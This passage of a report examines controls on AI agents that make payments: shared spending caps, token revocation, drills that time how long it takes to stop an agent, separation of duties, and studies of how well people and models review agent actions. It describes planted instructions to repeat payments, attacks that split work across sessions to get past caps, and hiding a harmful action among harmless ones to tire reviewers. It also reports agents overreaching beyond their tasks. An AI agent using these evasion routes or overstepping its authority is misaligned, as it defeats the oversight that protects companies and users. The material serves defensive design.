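The agent could send another outside email, but the sub-agent could not. Muruaga proves that no agent in such a chain can reach more resources than the one before it. The proof covers a single chain, so a company that runs several sub-agents in parallel still has to make them use one shared record.

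Five further ceilings limit the number of irreversible effects, the depth of delegation, the sensitivity of the data, the combination of different domains and the cost of computing. The system suspends a session that exceeds any of them. In one test, an agent was allowed two transfers, and the system blocked its attempt at a third. None of the ceilings limits the total money paid out, so a payables department would have to add one that does.

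The checks took a fraction of a millisecond, but they prevented some legitimate work. On AgentDojo, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could. These drops reflect the whole system, which also forbids certain combinations of actions.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, give each permission its own number of uses. If a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, the permission specifies the tool, the recipient, the amount and one use. A program outside the model keeps track:

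1. Before the payment, it checks the permission and reserves the one use, in a single step that nothing can interrupt.
2. If the payment goes through, the use is spent.
3. If the payment definitely did not happen, the use becomes available again.
4. If the outcome is unclear, the use stays reserved until someone finds out.

A planted instruction to repeat the payment then fails, because no uses remain. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2 percentage points. On AgentLAB, where the harmful step comes only after several legitimate ones, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3%. ToolFence also checks where each recipient and amount came from, so these figures don't show how much the budgets contributed.

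A budget limits how much an agent can spend, but it does not ensure that the payments are correct. An agent with $60,000 left can spend all of it on the wrong suppliers. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a monitor that allows an action only while the grant is still valid and the budget has not been exceeded, and it states that an action can pass these checks without serving the user's intent.

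### What the pauses cost

Capping the agent at $60,000 between checks would limit the loss from a mistake to what the analyst could lose in four hours by hand. The agent would release 30 average payments in 90 seconds, then wait for a check. It would pause about 167 times to clear the $10 million queue. If each check took five minutes, someone would spend about 14 hours on them.

That is still far better than 83 working days. But a person who has to check a batch every 90 seconds of agent time is unlikely to do it well for long. Splitting the queue into weekly tasks doesn't reduce the total number of checks, but it spreads them out, since a list of 300 invoices needs only ten.

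The company can reduce the total by treating payments differently depending on how easily it could get the money back. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that accountable people decide in advance which actions are reversible and which need review first, and revisit those decisions as conditions change. For payments, a good guide is whether the company has paid the same bank account before.

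Suppose $9 million of the queued payments would go to accounts the company has paid many times, and the owners would return three-quarters of any money sent by mistake. The other $1 million would go to new or recently changed accounts, and the company would recover none of the money sent to them by mistake.

| Arrangement | Cap for known accounts | Cap for new accounts | Pauses | Largest loss after recovery |
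|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cap for everything | $60,000 shared | $60,000 shared | 167 | $60,000 |
| Two caps, same loss | $144,000 | $24,000 | 105 | $60,000 |
| Two caps, larger loss | $720,000 | $24,000 | 55 | $204,000 |

If the assumptions about recovery are right, the second arrangement removes more than a third of the pauses at no extra risk. The third removes two-thirds of them but more than triples the possible loss. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the company can afford to lose, and JASON would have started with that amount. The $60,000 figure came from how slowly a person works, and nobody chose it as the most the company should risk.

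Payment history has to be tied to the bank account, not the supplier's name. Otherwise, a fraudster who gets a supplier's bank details changed will inherit that supplier's good record. A fraudster could also build up a history by sending a few small bills before a large one, so an unusually large payment to a known account should count against the lower cap.

### How limits fail

The most common mistake is probably to set a separate limit for each agent. If each of the analyst's ten agents has its own $60,000 cap, the analyst can release $600,000 before anyone checks. Zhou and Zhang give a smaller example, in which an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents. Each buys one item, so together they buy two, although neither exceeds its own limit. The operator's agents therefore need to share one limit on their combined total. A limit on the total for each supplier,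 across all analysts, is also useful because the same misleading invoice might fool several analysts' agents.

Counting per session has a similar weakness. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants on *Bounded Agents*, and the only one that succeeded split the work between two sessions, reading data in the first and sending it in the second. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that an agent should not be able to start a new session. Instead, the system creates one when the owner starts a task, and any sub-agents inherit the session's history. That stops the agent from resetting its own record, but an operator who starts twenty tasks a day still gets the full limit twenty times, so the company also needs a daily limit on the total across sessions.

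Simultaneous requests can break a limit that holds when requests are tested one at a time. Suppose $10,000 remains under the cap and ten agents each request a $10,000 payment at the same instant. If the finance system reads the balance for all ten before it subtracts anything, every request passes and $100,000 goes out. ToolFence prevents this by checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step. An auditor can test for the problem by sending simultaneous requests to a copy of the system that moves no money.

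If an agent sends a payment and receives no reply, the payment may still have gone through, and trying again would then pay the supplier twice. Payment software normally prevents this by giving both attempts the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the payment in two or use a different tool, and the new attempt would have a new identifier. It is safer for the finance system to identify payments by invoice number, which stays the same whatever the agent tries, and to refuse to pay more than the invoiced total.

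Spending limits don't prevent bulk reading. An agent that copies all 40,000 supplier records spends no money, and ToolFence exempts reading from its budgets. A limit on the number of requests might not help either, because a single request can return the whole file. The company should instead count the records the agent reads. The agent that pays this week's invoices needs 220 supplier records, so a cap of 250 different records would leave a little room and still stop a bulk copy almost immediately.

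### Withdrawing authority

Suppose a supervisor sees that the agent is paying the wrong invoices and withdraws its authority. Many systems check a token by verifying its signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. Such a system will keep accepting the agent's token until it expires. The token could have up to 30 minutes left, enough time for the agent to release another 600 payments.

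The company can shorten the tokens' lifetime, have the finance system check each payment with the server, or block the agent in the finance system. One-minute tokens would cut the remaining payments to about 20. Weaknesses in token handling are common. A NIST draft described poor protection, validation and revocation of tokens as a serious risk to federal systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

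Sub-agents have their own tokens, which may keep working after the parent's token has stopped. The server needs to record which grants came from which so that it can cancel them together, as DelegateGuard does. Sub-agents shared by several people are harder to handle. If two analysts use the same invoice checker, stopping one analyst's work should not stop the other's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as at least one independent grant for it remains valid.

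What happens to an action depends on how far it has got:

| State of the action | Effect of withdrawing authority | What else the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not requested it | Blocks it, once every system refuses the token | Confirm that they all do |
| It is waiting in the company's own queue | Possibly none | Cancel it, or check authority again before release |
| The bank has received it | None | Ask the bank to cancel it or recall the money |
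| The outcome is unknown | Blocks a retry | Ask the bank, and keep the amount reserved meanwhile |
| The agent has read the data | Blocks further reading | Delete the copies and restrict what the agent can send |
| The agent has sent the data to an outsider | None | Deal with the disclosure |

Keeping an amount reserved can delay other work if the bank is slow to reply, but releasing it too soon could let the agent exceed its cap.

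Silverlock's procedure for reducing an agent's permissions during a task would also work for stopping an agent completely. Each component that enforces the rules stops using the old ones and discards its stored decisions. The harness, which carries out the agent's tool calls, cancels work started under the old rules or lets it finish, and the network closes or rechecks open connections. Every component must then confirm that it has made the change, and a missing confirmation counts as a failure. For payments, the company should cancel the old work, because letting it finish would mean paying more wrong invoices.

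### Measuring the time to stop

The company can measure its time to stop with a drill in a copy of the payment system that moves no money. Somebody adds a batch of invoices that the agent should not pay but will, and the people on duty respond as they normally would. The clock starts at the first wrong payment and stops when no more can take effect. A drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
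| 10:00:00 | The agent releases the first wrong payment |
| 10:02:30 | A program that compares payments with invoices raises an alert |
| 10:04:30 | The supervisor decides to stop the agent |
| 10:04:45 | The supervisor withdraws its authority |
| 10:06:15 | The last payment leaves, using a token that was still valid |

The time to stop is six minutes and 15 seconds, enough for 125 payments totaling $250,000. Most of that time went to noticing the problem and deciding how to respond, and pressing the button took only 15 seconds. A company that tested only the button would therefore have missed almost all of the delay. Written instructions on when to stop an agent, which Knight's technicians lacked, would shorten the decision.

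People respond faster when they know a drill is coming, so some drills should be unannounced. Others should be held in the evening or while the usual supervisor is on leave. The company should also run drills with ten agents, with sub-agents working and with payments queued, and check afterwards that no scheduled job restarts a stopped agent.

The result can then set the rate limit. If the company can afford to lose $200,000 and its bucket holds $60,000, the refill rate over six and a quarter minutes can be at most

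r = ($200,000 − $60,000) ÷ 6.25 = $22,400 a minute

At that rate the agent would clear the $10 million queue in about seven and a half hours without any scheduled pauses. Because the bucket counts dollars, the limit also holds if an attacker chooses the largest invoices. This protection depends on somebody noticing the problem as quickly as they did in the drill, so the company would still want a cumulative cap in case nobody does.

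## Separating duties when one person directs many agents

Caps limit the loss from a mistake, but a dishonest analyst might settle for the $60,000 a cap allows. To prevent fraud, the payables company separates the payables and bank-details roles and requires a supervisor's approval above $10,000. Both rules compare user accounts, but a person who directs agents can act through several.

### Two accounts, one person

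Suppose the company has one agent prepare payments above $10,000 and gives another agent the supervisor's permission to approve them. The analyst starts both agents and writes their instructions. One prepares a $45,000 payment, and the other approves it. The finance system checks that the two accounts differ, that each has the right role, and that neither has both roles. Every check passes, and the log shows a preparer and an approver. But the analyst both chose the payment and decided what the approving agent would accept.

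*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports an example from Microsoft's guidance in which one agent prepares financial transactions and another validates them. The paper also quotes the objection that agents can get round the ban on self-approval by approving each other's requests.

Software developers have met the same problem with automated accounts. An earlier edition of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a standard for protecting software from tampering, lists it as "Single actor controls multiple accounts". Someone who controls a robot account as well as their own can submit a change from one and approve it from the other. The document recommends tracking which reviewers can control a robot, and then either barring robots from contributing and reviewing or requiring more human reviewers.

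### What AuthorityLens measures

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how many parties an action really needs. The method starts from outcomes, such as compensation arriving in a bank client's account. Requesting the payment and approving it are contributions to that outcome. The participants, called principals, are the people and agents that hold permissions and whose actions the system can attribute to them.

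A group of participants is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let the group bring it about without anyone else. The group is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any single member would make it insufficient.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three banks. In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments. In bank B, the handler can pay clients directly. In bank C, the handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve it. If compensating the client is the only outcome that matters, the measures are:

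| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient coalitions | None | {handler} | {handler, reviewer} |
| System authority | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Authority separation | Undefined | 1 | 2 |
| Handler's authority | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

System authority is the share of outcomes that the system can achieve at all. Authority separation is the average number of participants that an achievable outcome needs. For n outcomes, of which k are achievable:

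system authority = k ÷ n

authority separation = (sum of m(x) over the achievable outcomes) ÷ k

authority of participant p = (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all outcomes) ÷ n

Here m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition that can achieve outcome x, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes p. If no minimal coalition for x includes p, x adds nothing to p's authority.

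The calculation covers every situation that a configuration permits. If bank C let the handler pay alone at weekends, m(x) would be 1, however strict the bank's weekday rules were.

By these measures, adding agents does not necessarily add checks. Suppose bank B adds an agent that can pay clients directly. The handler and the agent can each pay alone, so the coalitions are now {handler} and {agent}, and the handler's authority stays at 1. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. In bank C, every payment requires the added reviewer, which cuts the handler's authority to 1/2. They call this authority separation. Ten copies of the payables agent are a case of replication, because each can release payments without the others.

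### Thirteen configurations of three programming agents

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, three agents that write and run software. They drew up 599 outcomes in 46 categories, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. For each of 13 configurations, they used the agents' source code and experiments in simulated environments to work out who could achieve each outcome. Nine of the results are:

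| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

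In Codex's Ask mode, the agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone, and the other 279 also need the user's approval:

(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 = 1.467

In Full Access, the agent can achieve all 599 outcomes alone. This mode adds only two outcomes; its main effect is to let the agent achieve 279 others without a second party. An auditor who compared lists of what the agent can do in each mode would find almost no difference.

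OpenCode's Plan mode allows exactly the same outcomes as its Build mode, even though the main agent in Plan mode cannot edit files in the ordinary way. None of these outcomes needs a second participant. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, by contrast, cuts the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76. An administrator therefore cannot tell from a mode's name how restrictive it is.

With model review, Gemini CLI uses Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, as an extra reviewer. The reviewer becomes necessary for 541 of the 552 outcomes, which adds 541 ÷ 552 = 0.98 to the average and raises it from 1.857 to 2.837 in the default mode. In Yolo mode the average rises to 1.993, which is higher than in Codex's Ask mode, although a person has to confirm only seven of the outcomes. The average counts a second participant the same way whether it is a person or a model.

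Codex's "Approve for me" mode has the same average as Ask, but a model gives the approvals. That model can also achieve 134 of the outcomes by itself. In a payables department, this would be like letting the supervisor release payments without the analyst. A company should therefore check what an approver can do alone as well as what it can approve.

Agents mostly had the same authority as the agents that created them. In Ask mode, the main Codex agent and each agent it starts have an authority of 0.764. OpenCode's helper for exploring code has the same authority as its main agent, 0.896, although the helper's job sounds much narrower.

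These figures measure which outcomes are possible, not how often they occur or how much harm they do. A user who approves every request without reading it counts the same as one who checks each carefully. All 599 outcomes have equal weight, and the results apply only to the versions that Chen and colleagues examined. They may also have missed ways to achieve an outcome, so some outcomes might need fewer participants than they found.

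### Counting people instead of accounts

AuthorityLens counts every reviewer as a separate participant, even if the same person directs both the reviewer and the agent under review. A company worried about fraud needs to know how many people an outcome requires. The calculation below, which Chen and colleagues did not carry out, extends the method to count people instead.

1. List the minimal sufficient coalitions for the outcome, as AuthorityLens does.
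2. Replace each agent with its accountable operator, the person who can direct it. If several people can each direct it alone, try each of them.
3. Count the different people in each coalition. The smallest count is the number of people the outcome needs.

Suppose the payables company also has an agent that can edit suppliers' bank details. Because it runs under a service identity, it can edit them for anyone who directs it. The bank-details editor normally directs it, but a manager has let the analyst use it too, to correct misspelled addresses. The risk is that the company sends a supplier's payment to a newly entered bank account.

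| Coalition of accounts | Smallest group of people behind it |
|---|---|
| Analyst and bank-details editor | Analyst and editor |
| Payables agent and bank-details editor | Analyst and editor |
| Analyst and bank-details agent | Analyst |
| Payables agent and bank-details agent | Analyst |

The outcome requires two accounts, but the analyst controls both and can achieve it alone. The company's rule against holding both roles has not caught this because no single account holds both.

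An auditor can find such conflicts without listing coalitions, by giving each person the roles of the agents they can direct:

effective roles(person) = the person's own roles ∪ the roles of every agent the person can direct

For the analyst, this gives {payables analyst, bank-details editor}, which breaks the company's rule. The consultancy Protiviti (2018) similarly warned that combining a software robot's permissions with those of the user who starts it can create conflicts.

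Delegation would remove this particular conflict because of the intersection rule. But in an office with dynamic separation of duties, an analyst is allowed to approve other people's payments. The analyst could therefore have one agent prepare a payment and another approve it, and the intersection rule would allow both steps. To prevent this, the finance system should compare the people named in the two tokens as well as the agents. If an agent uses a service identity, its token names no person, so the company needs a separate record of who can direct it.

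GitHub, which hosts software projects, applies a rule of this kind. According to its *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who has the Copilot agent write a change may approve it, but that approval does not count toward the number the project requires, so someone else has to approve the change.

Two recent GitHub features complicate this. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Since September, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and GitHub did not specify whether it covers changes that Copilot's own agent wrote. If it does, a project that requires one approval could accept a change with only one person involved. Administrators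 should test this before turning the setting on.

The right count also depends on what the company wants to guard against. In Codex's Ask mode, the user both directs the agent and approves its requests, so even the 279 outcomes that need approval involve only one person. That approval can protect the user from the agent's mistakes or from an attacker who has hijacked it, but it does not protect the company from the user.

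*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) groups components into the same "trust domain" if a given threat could affect them together, for example because they share an administrator or a key. If the threat is a dishonest operator, the operator and all their agents count as one party. If the threat is a planted instruction, two agents that read the same invoice may also have to count as one party, even if different people direct them. The payables company should therefore count the parties separately for each threat.

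Wu and colleagues also include the power to update, recover or disable a component. They work for a security company and applied the method to the company's own protocol. They found that an ordinary action needed five trust domains, but only three when they included the power to replace a certificate. Counting only the people who start an agent can give too high a number, because others may be able to change how the agent works.

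### Separating configuration from approval

Whoever sets an agent's instructions, thresholds or tools should not approve its output. A supervisor has a wider effect by changing an agent's threshold than by approving a single payment, because the change affects every later payment that the threshold covers.

Suppose an agent flags any invoice more than 20% above the supplier's usual amount. A supervisor tired of false alarms raises the threshold to 200%. The next day the agent flags nothing, so the same supervisor approves the whole batch. No one else has considered whether the new threshold makes sense. Even an honest supervisor who has misjudged a setting is likely to repeat the misjudgement when checking its results.

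The payables company could divide the work like this:

| Duty | Who does it | What that person may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the agent's instructions, thresholds and list of tools | Finance systems specialist | Approve those settings or the agent's payments |
| Approve changes to the settings | Financial controller | Write the changes |
| Start a payment run | Analyst | Change the settings or approve the payments |
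| Approve payments above $10,000 | Supervisor | Configure or direct an agent that prepares or approves them |

The company might manage with three people if the controller also acted as the supervisor. The controller would then approve both the settings and the payments, but the specialist would still have to write the settings and the analyst would have to start the run.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which one person drafts the rules that govern the agents, two others must sign them, and the agents cannot write to the place where the company stores those rules. If the rest of the system is sound, an attacker who has hijacked an agent cannot rewrite its rules without also compromising two people's identities.

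Agents also need limits on how they configure each other. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can grant authority to the agents it creates but never to itself. In one suggested arrangement, one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs the program but cannot change it. An attacker who hijacks only one of these agents cannot complete a harmful change. But if the same operator directs both agents, they count as one party, so the split does not prevent fraud by that operator.

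Separation of duties needs to cover administrators too, because they can often switch a control off. SLSA's list of threats recommends that administrators follow the same rules as everyone else, and that changes to the controls go through a separate review.

### The precedent of software robots

Companies faced much of this problem earlier with robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats programmed steps in office applications, such as copying figures from one system to another. RPA is simple enough for people outside the IT department to build their own automations, called robots. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide for US agencies, warns that one person could develop, test and operate a robot within days.

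The guide recommends giving those three jobs to different parties:

1. A certified developer builds the robot in a controlled environment.
2. The developer and a separate tester test it.
3. The process owner, who did the task before automation, checks the results.
4. An administrator moves the robot into live use and monitors it. The administrator has no access to the development environment, so they cannot alter the code there.

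The guide also recommends that people approve certain categories of transaction before the robot continues, even though this makes the process less efficient, because a robot may handle millions or even billions of dollars.

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), a paper commissioned by COSO, similarly recommends that the people who develop and test a change to a robot should not be able to move it into live use. Anyone who wants a change should submit a formal request that gives the reason, expected effect and risks. The paper also recommends that companies keep an inventory of robots that run unattended, and check whether a new robot weakens or bypasses an existing control. Protiviti found that this can happen by accident when a team combines several activities into one automated process and joins duties that the company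 had kept apart.

These controls work well for robots because robots, like batch programs, follow fixed steps. The federal guide even treats robots as less risky than human users in this respect. But an analyst who can type any request into a tested and approved agent can change its task without going through a tester or an administrator.

A fixed template for the weekly payment run solves part of this problem, because the analyst cannot change the instructions the company tested. When work needs free-form requests, the company should treat whoever writes the request as having configured the agent, and have someone else approve the output.

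SLSA's current *Source* standard similarly requires two "trusted persons", who must be human, to agree to changes at its highest level. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that follows one operator's free-form instructions is hard to fit into that exemption, because those instructions can change its behaviour as much as new code would.

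To apply any of these rules, a company needs to know who is responsible for each agent. The General Services Administration's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021, updated 2025) offers a starting point. For each digital worker, a category that includes AI agents, US agencies record a sponsor who answers for compliance and a custodian who handles day-to-day management. They also check the digital worker's access for separation-of-duties conflicts.

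Under the playbook, a custodian should have access comparable to the digital worker's, so the payables analyst, who may not edit bank details, could not be the custodian of the bank-details agent. For the recount, the register should list everyone who can start the agent or change its instructions, as well as the sponsor and custodian. Sponsors and custodians reconfirm their responsibility every six or twelve months under the playbook, but the list of people who can start an agent may change weekly, so the company should take that list directly from the system that runs the agent.

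### Teams too small to separate duties

Suppose one bookkeeper handles all of a small firm's finances, directing agents that prepare payments, release them and reconcile the bank account. The owner does not use the agents. Adding an agent to approve payments might catch some mistakes, but it would not be a safeguard against the bookkeeper, who would direct that agent too.

Software projects with a single maintainer have the same difficulty. SLSA (2025) proposed two-party review only for the highest level of its source standard because small projects can find it very hard to arrange. They can still reach the lower levels without claiming a check they do not have. To reduce the work for projects that do have a second person, SLSA suggested that reviews cover security-relevant properties. The small firm's owner could similarly concentrate on changes to bank details, payments to new accounts,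 and changes to the agents' settings.

Auditors have long dealt with companies of this size. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of US public companies, covers separation of duties and its alternatives in its guidance for smaller companies, *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009). In these companies, auditors can look more closely at senior managers' direct involvement in daily business, according to CFO's *PCAOB to Auditors* (2009). One example concerns a finance chief's part in the controls over bank reconciliations, which compare a company's own records with its bank statements.

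The small firm could use a similar compensating control, in which the owner compares payments with invoices. For this to work as a substitute for separate duties:

- The reviewer must not direct or configure the agents.
- The bank statement should come straight from the bank, because an agent that prepares a summary could leave out the payment that matters.
- The owner should record which payments they checked and what they asked about, so that an auditor has evidence of the review.

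The owner also has to check the statement more often than when the bookkeeper worked by hand, because agents can make more wrong payments in a month than a person could. A daily cap makes less frequent reviews safer. With a cap of $20,000 a day and a review after every five working days, no more than $100,000 can leave before the owner looks. The owner should control the cap, because a bookkeeper who could raise it could increase the amount at risk between reviews.

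If the owner also directs the agents, for example while the bookkeeper is on holiday, the owner's review is no longer a check by a second person. The firm could then have an outside accountant get the statements from the bank and check the payments from that period.

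## How well people and models review an agent's actions

A supervisor has to approve the payables company's payments above $10,000, but AuthorityLens can't show how many bad payments this would stop. That number depends on how often a reviewer notices a bad request among the good ones. Recent experiments have measured this for people and for models that review in their place.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

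Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in which the tool asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks each action, judged the same commands.

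| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the commands and the model caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the model alone and 800 more than people alone.

If people's errors had nothing to do with the model's, both would have missed about 100 commands:

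910 × 116 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 100

People and the model both missed 110 commands, so some were probably hard for either to recognise. But people added little mainly because they caught few commands overall. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, people would have caught about 16 of the model's 116 misses instead of six, and the combined rate would still have been only 90.5%.

The rate at which people blocked dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

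The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Each saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether catching one makes people more careful afterwards. Anthropic also sells the model that did better, and it does not report what share of harmless commands the model blocked in these sessions. That share matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

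### What approval rates leave out

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This difference does not prove that people read the plans and approve everything else without reading it.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches bad requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad, as was the case in the experiment with planted commands. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has little to do with danger.

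Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. This is good evidence that people find the prompts a burden, but it doesn't measure how well they would judge a request they did read.

Reading approval prompts carefully may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed, and a few involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. People tend to report things that went wrong, so these numbers do not show how often approvals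 fail.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they decide. The researchers interviewed 18 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Practitioners who said they | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
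| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

These are self-reports, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts and social media. Still, participants describe a sensible way to save effort, which is to glance at most requests and look closely at the ones that seem risky. But they judge risk by what the prompt displays, so someone who looks harder at deletions would still approve the setup script if it deleted files.

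Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the harm.

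### Rules written in advance

People could avoid most prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

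One group approved every action individually. For a second group, a model allowed 8 of the necessary actions and sent the other 10 to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Model chooses what to ask | Own rules |
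|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

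The rules were weak because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which left the decision to the person. Most of the overreach therefore reached people as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of it. Only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked both unwanted actions without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People in all three groups felt similarly in control.

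Yan could not determine why people with their own rules approved more. They may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk. Some approvals were also not mistakes in the ordinary sense. The study counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach, but 88% of the first group allowed it and many travellers would welcome it. The study lasted about 11 minutes, and participants could not lose real money or data.

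Still, the first group blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw 18 requests in plain language, more than a third of which were outside the task. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous technical command in a much longer run of harmless ones. The length of the run, the wording and the rarity of bad requests could each explain the difference, and neither study separated their effects.

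### A simulation of a tired reviewer

If reviewing tires people, asking them about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. A model scores each action for risk, and the system sends any action above a chosen score to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests they have reviewed so far:

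r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity (C) of 25 catches everything dangerous in the first 25 requests. The chance of catching a dangerous request is 60% at the 45th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 programming actions, 83 of which were dangerous or at least needed approval. A system that sends the person too few actions lets dangerous ones pass without review, while one that sends too many tires the person before the dangerous ones arrive.

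| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the system sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action behind many harmless ones. If there are 50 harmless actions and the system sends 88% of them for approval, the harmful action arrives as roughly the 45th request, and the reviewer approves it 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26% of them, the reviewer is not yet tired and catches the harmful action.

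These results all follow from the curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from real people. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers also declined, but it started at about 17%, while the simulated reviewer's starts at 100%. With fewer prompts, people like those testers might triple their catch rate and still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest reasons why even a fresh reviewer may do badly. The person approving an agent's actions is often also its user, who wants the task finished. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they become less familiar with the details of work they no longer do themselves. This is a position paper with no new experiment, but its first reason is useful to the payables company. An analyst waiting for the agent to finish is probably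 a worse reviewer than a supervisor who has no stake in the payment run.

### How accurate model reviewers are

A model that reviews actions doesn't get tired, but it has to work out what the user meant to allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that does this from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The reviewer doesn't get the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the material the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

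In Anthropic's tests of this version, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the work of the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

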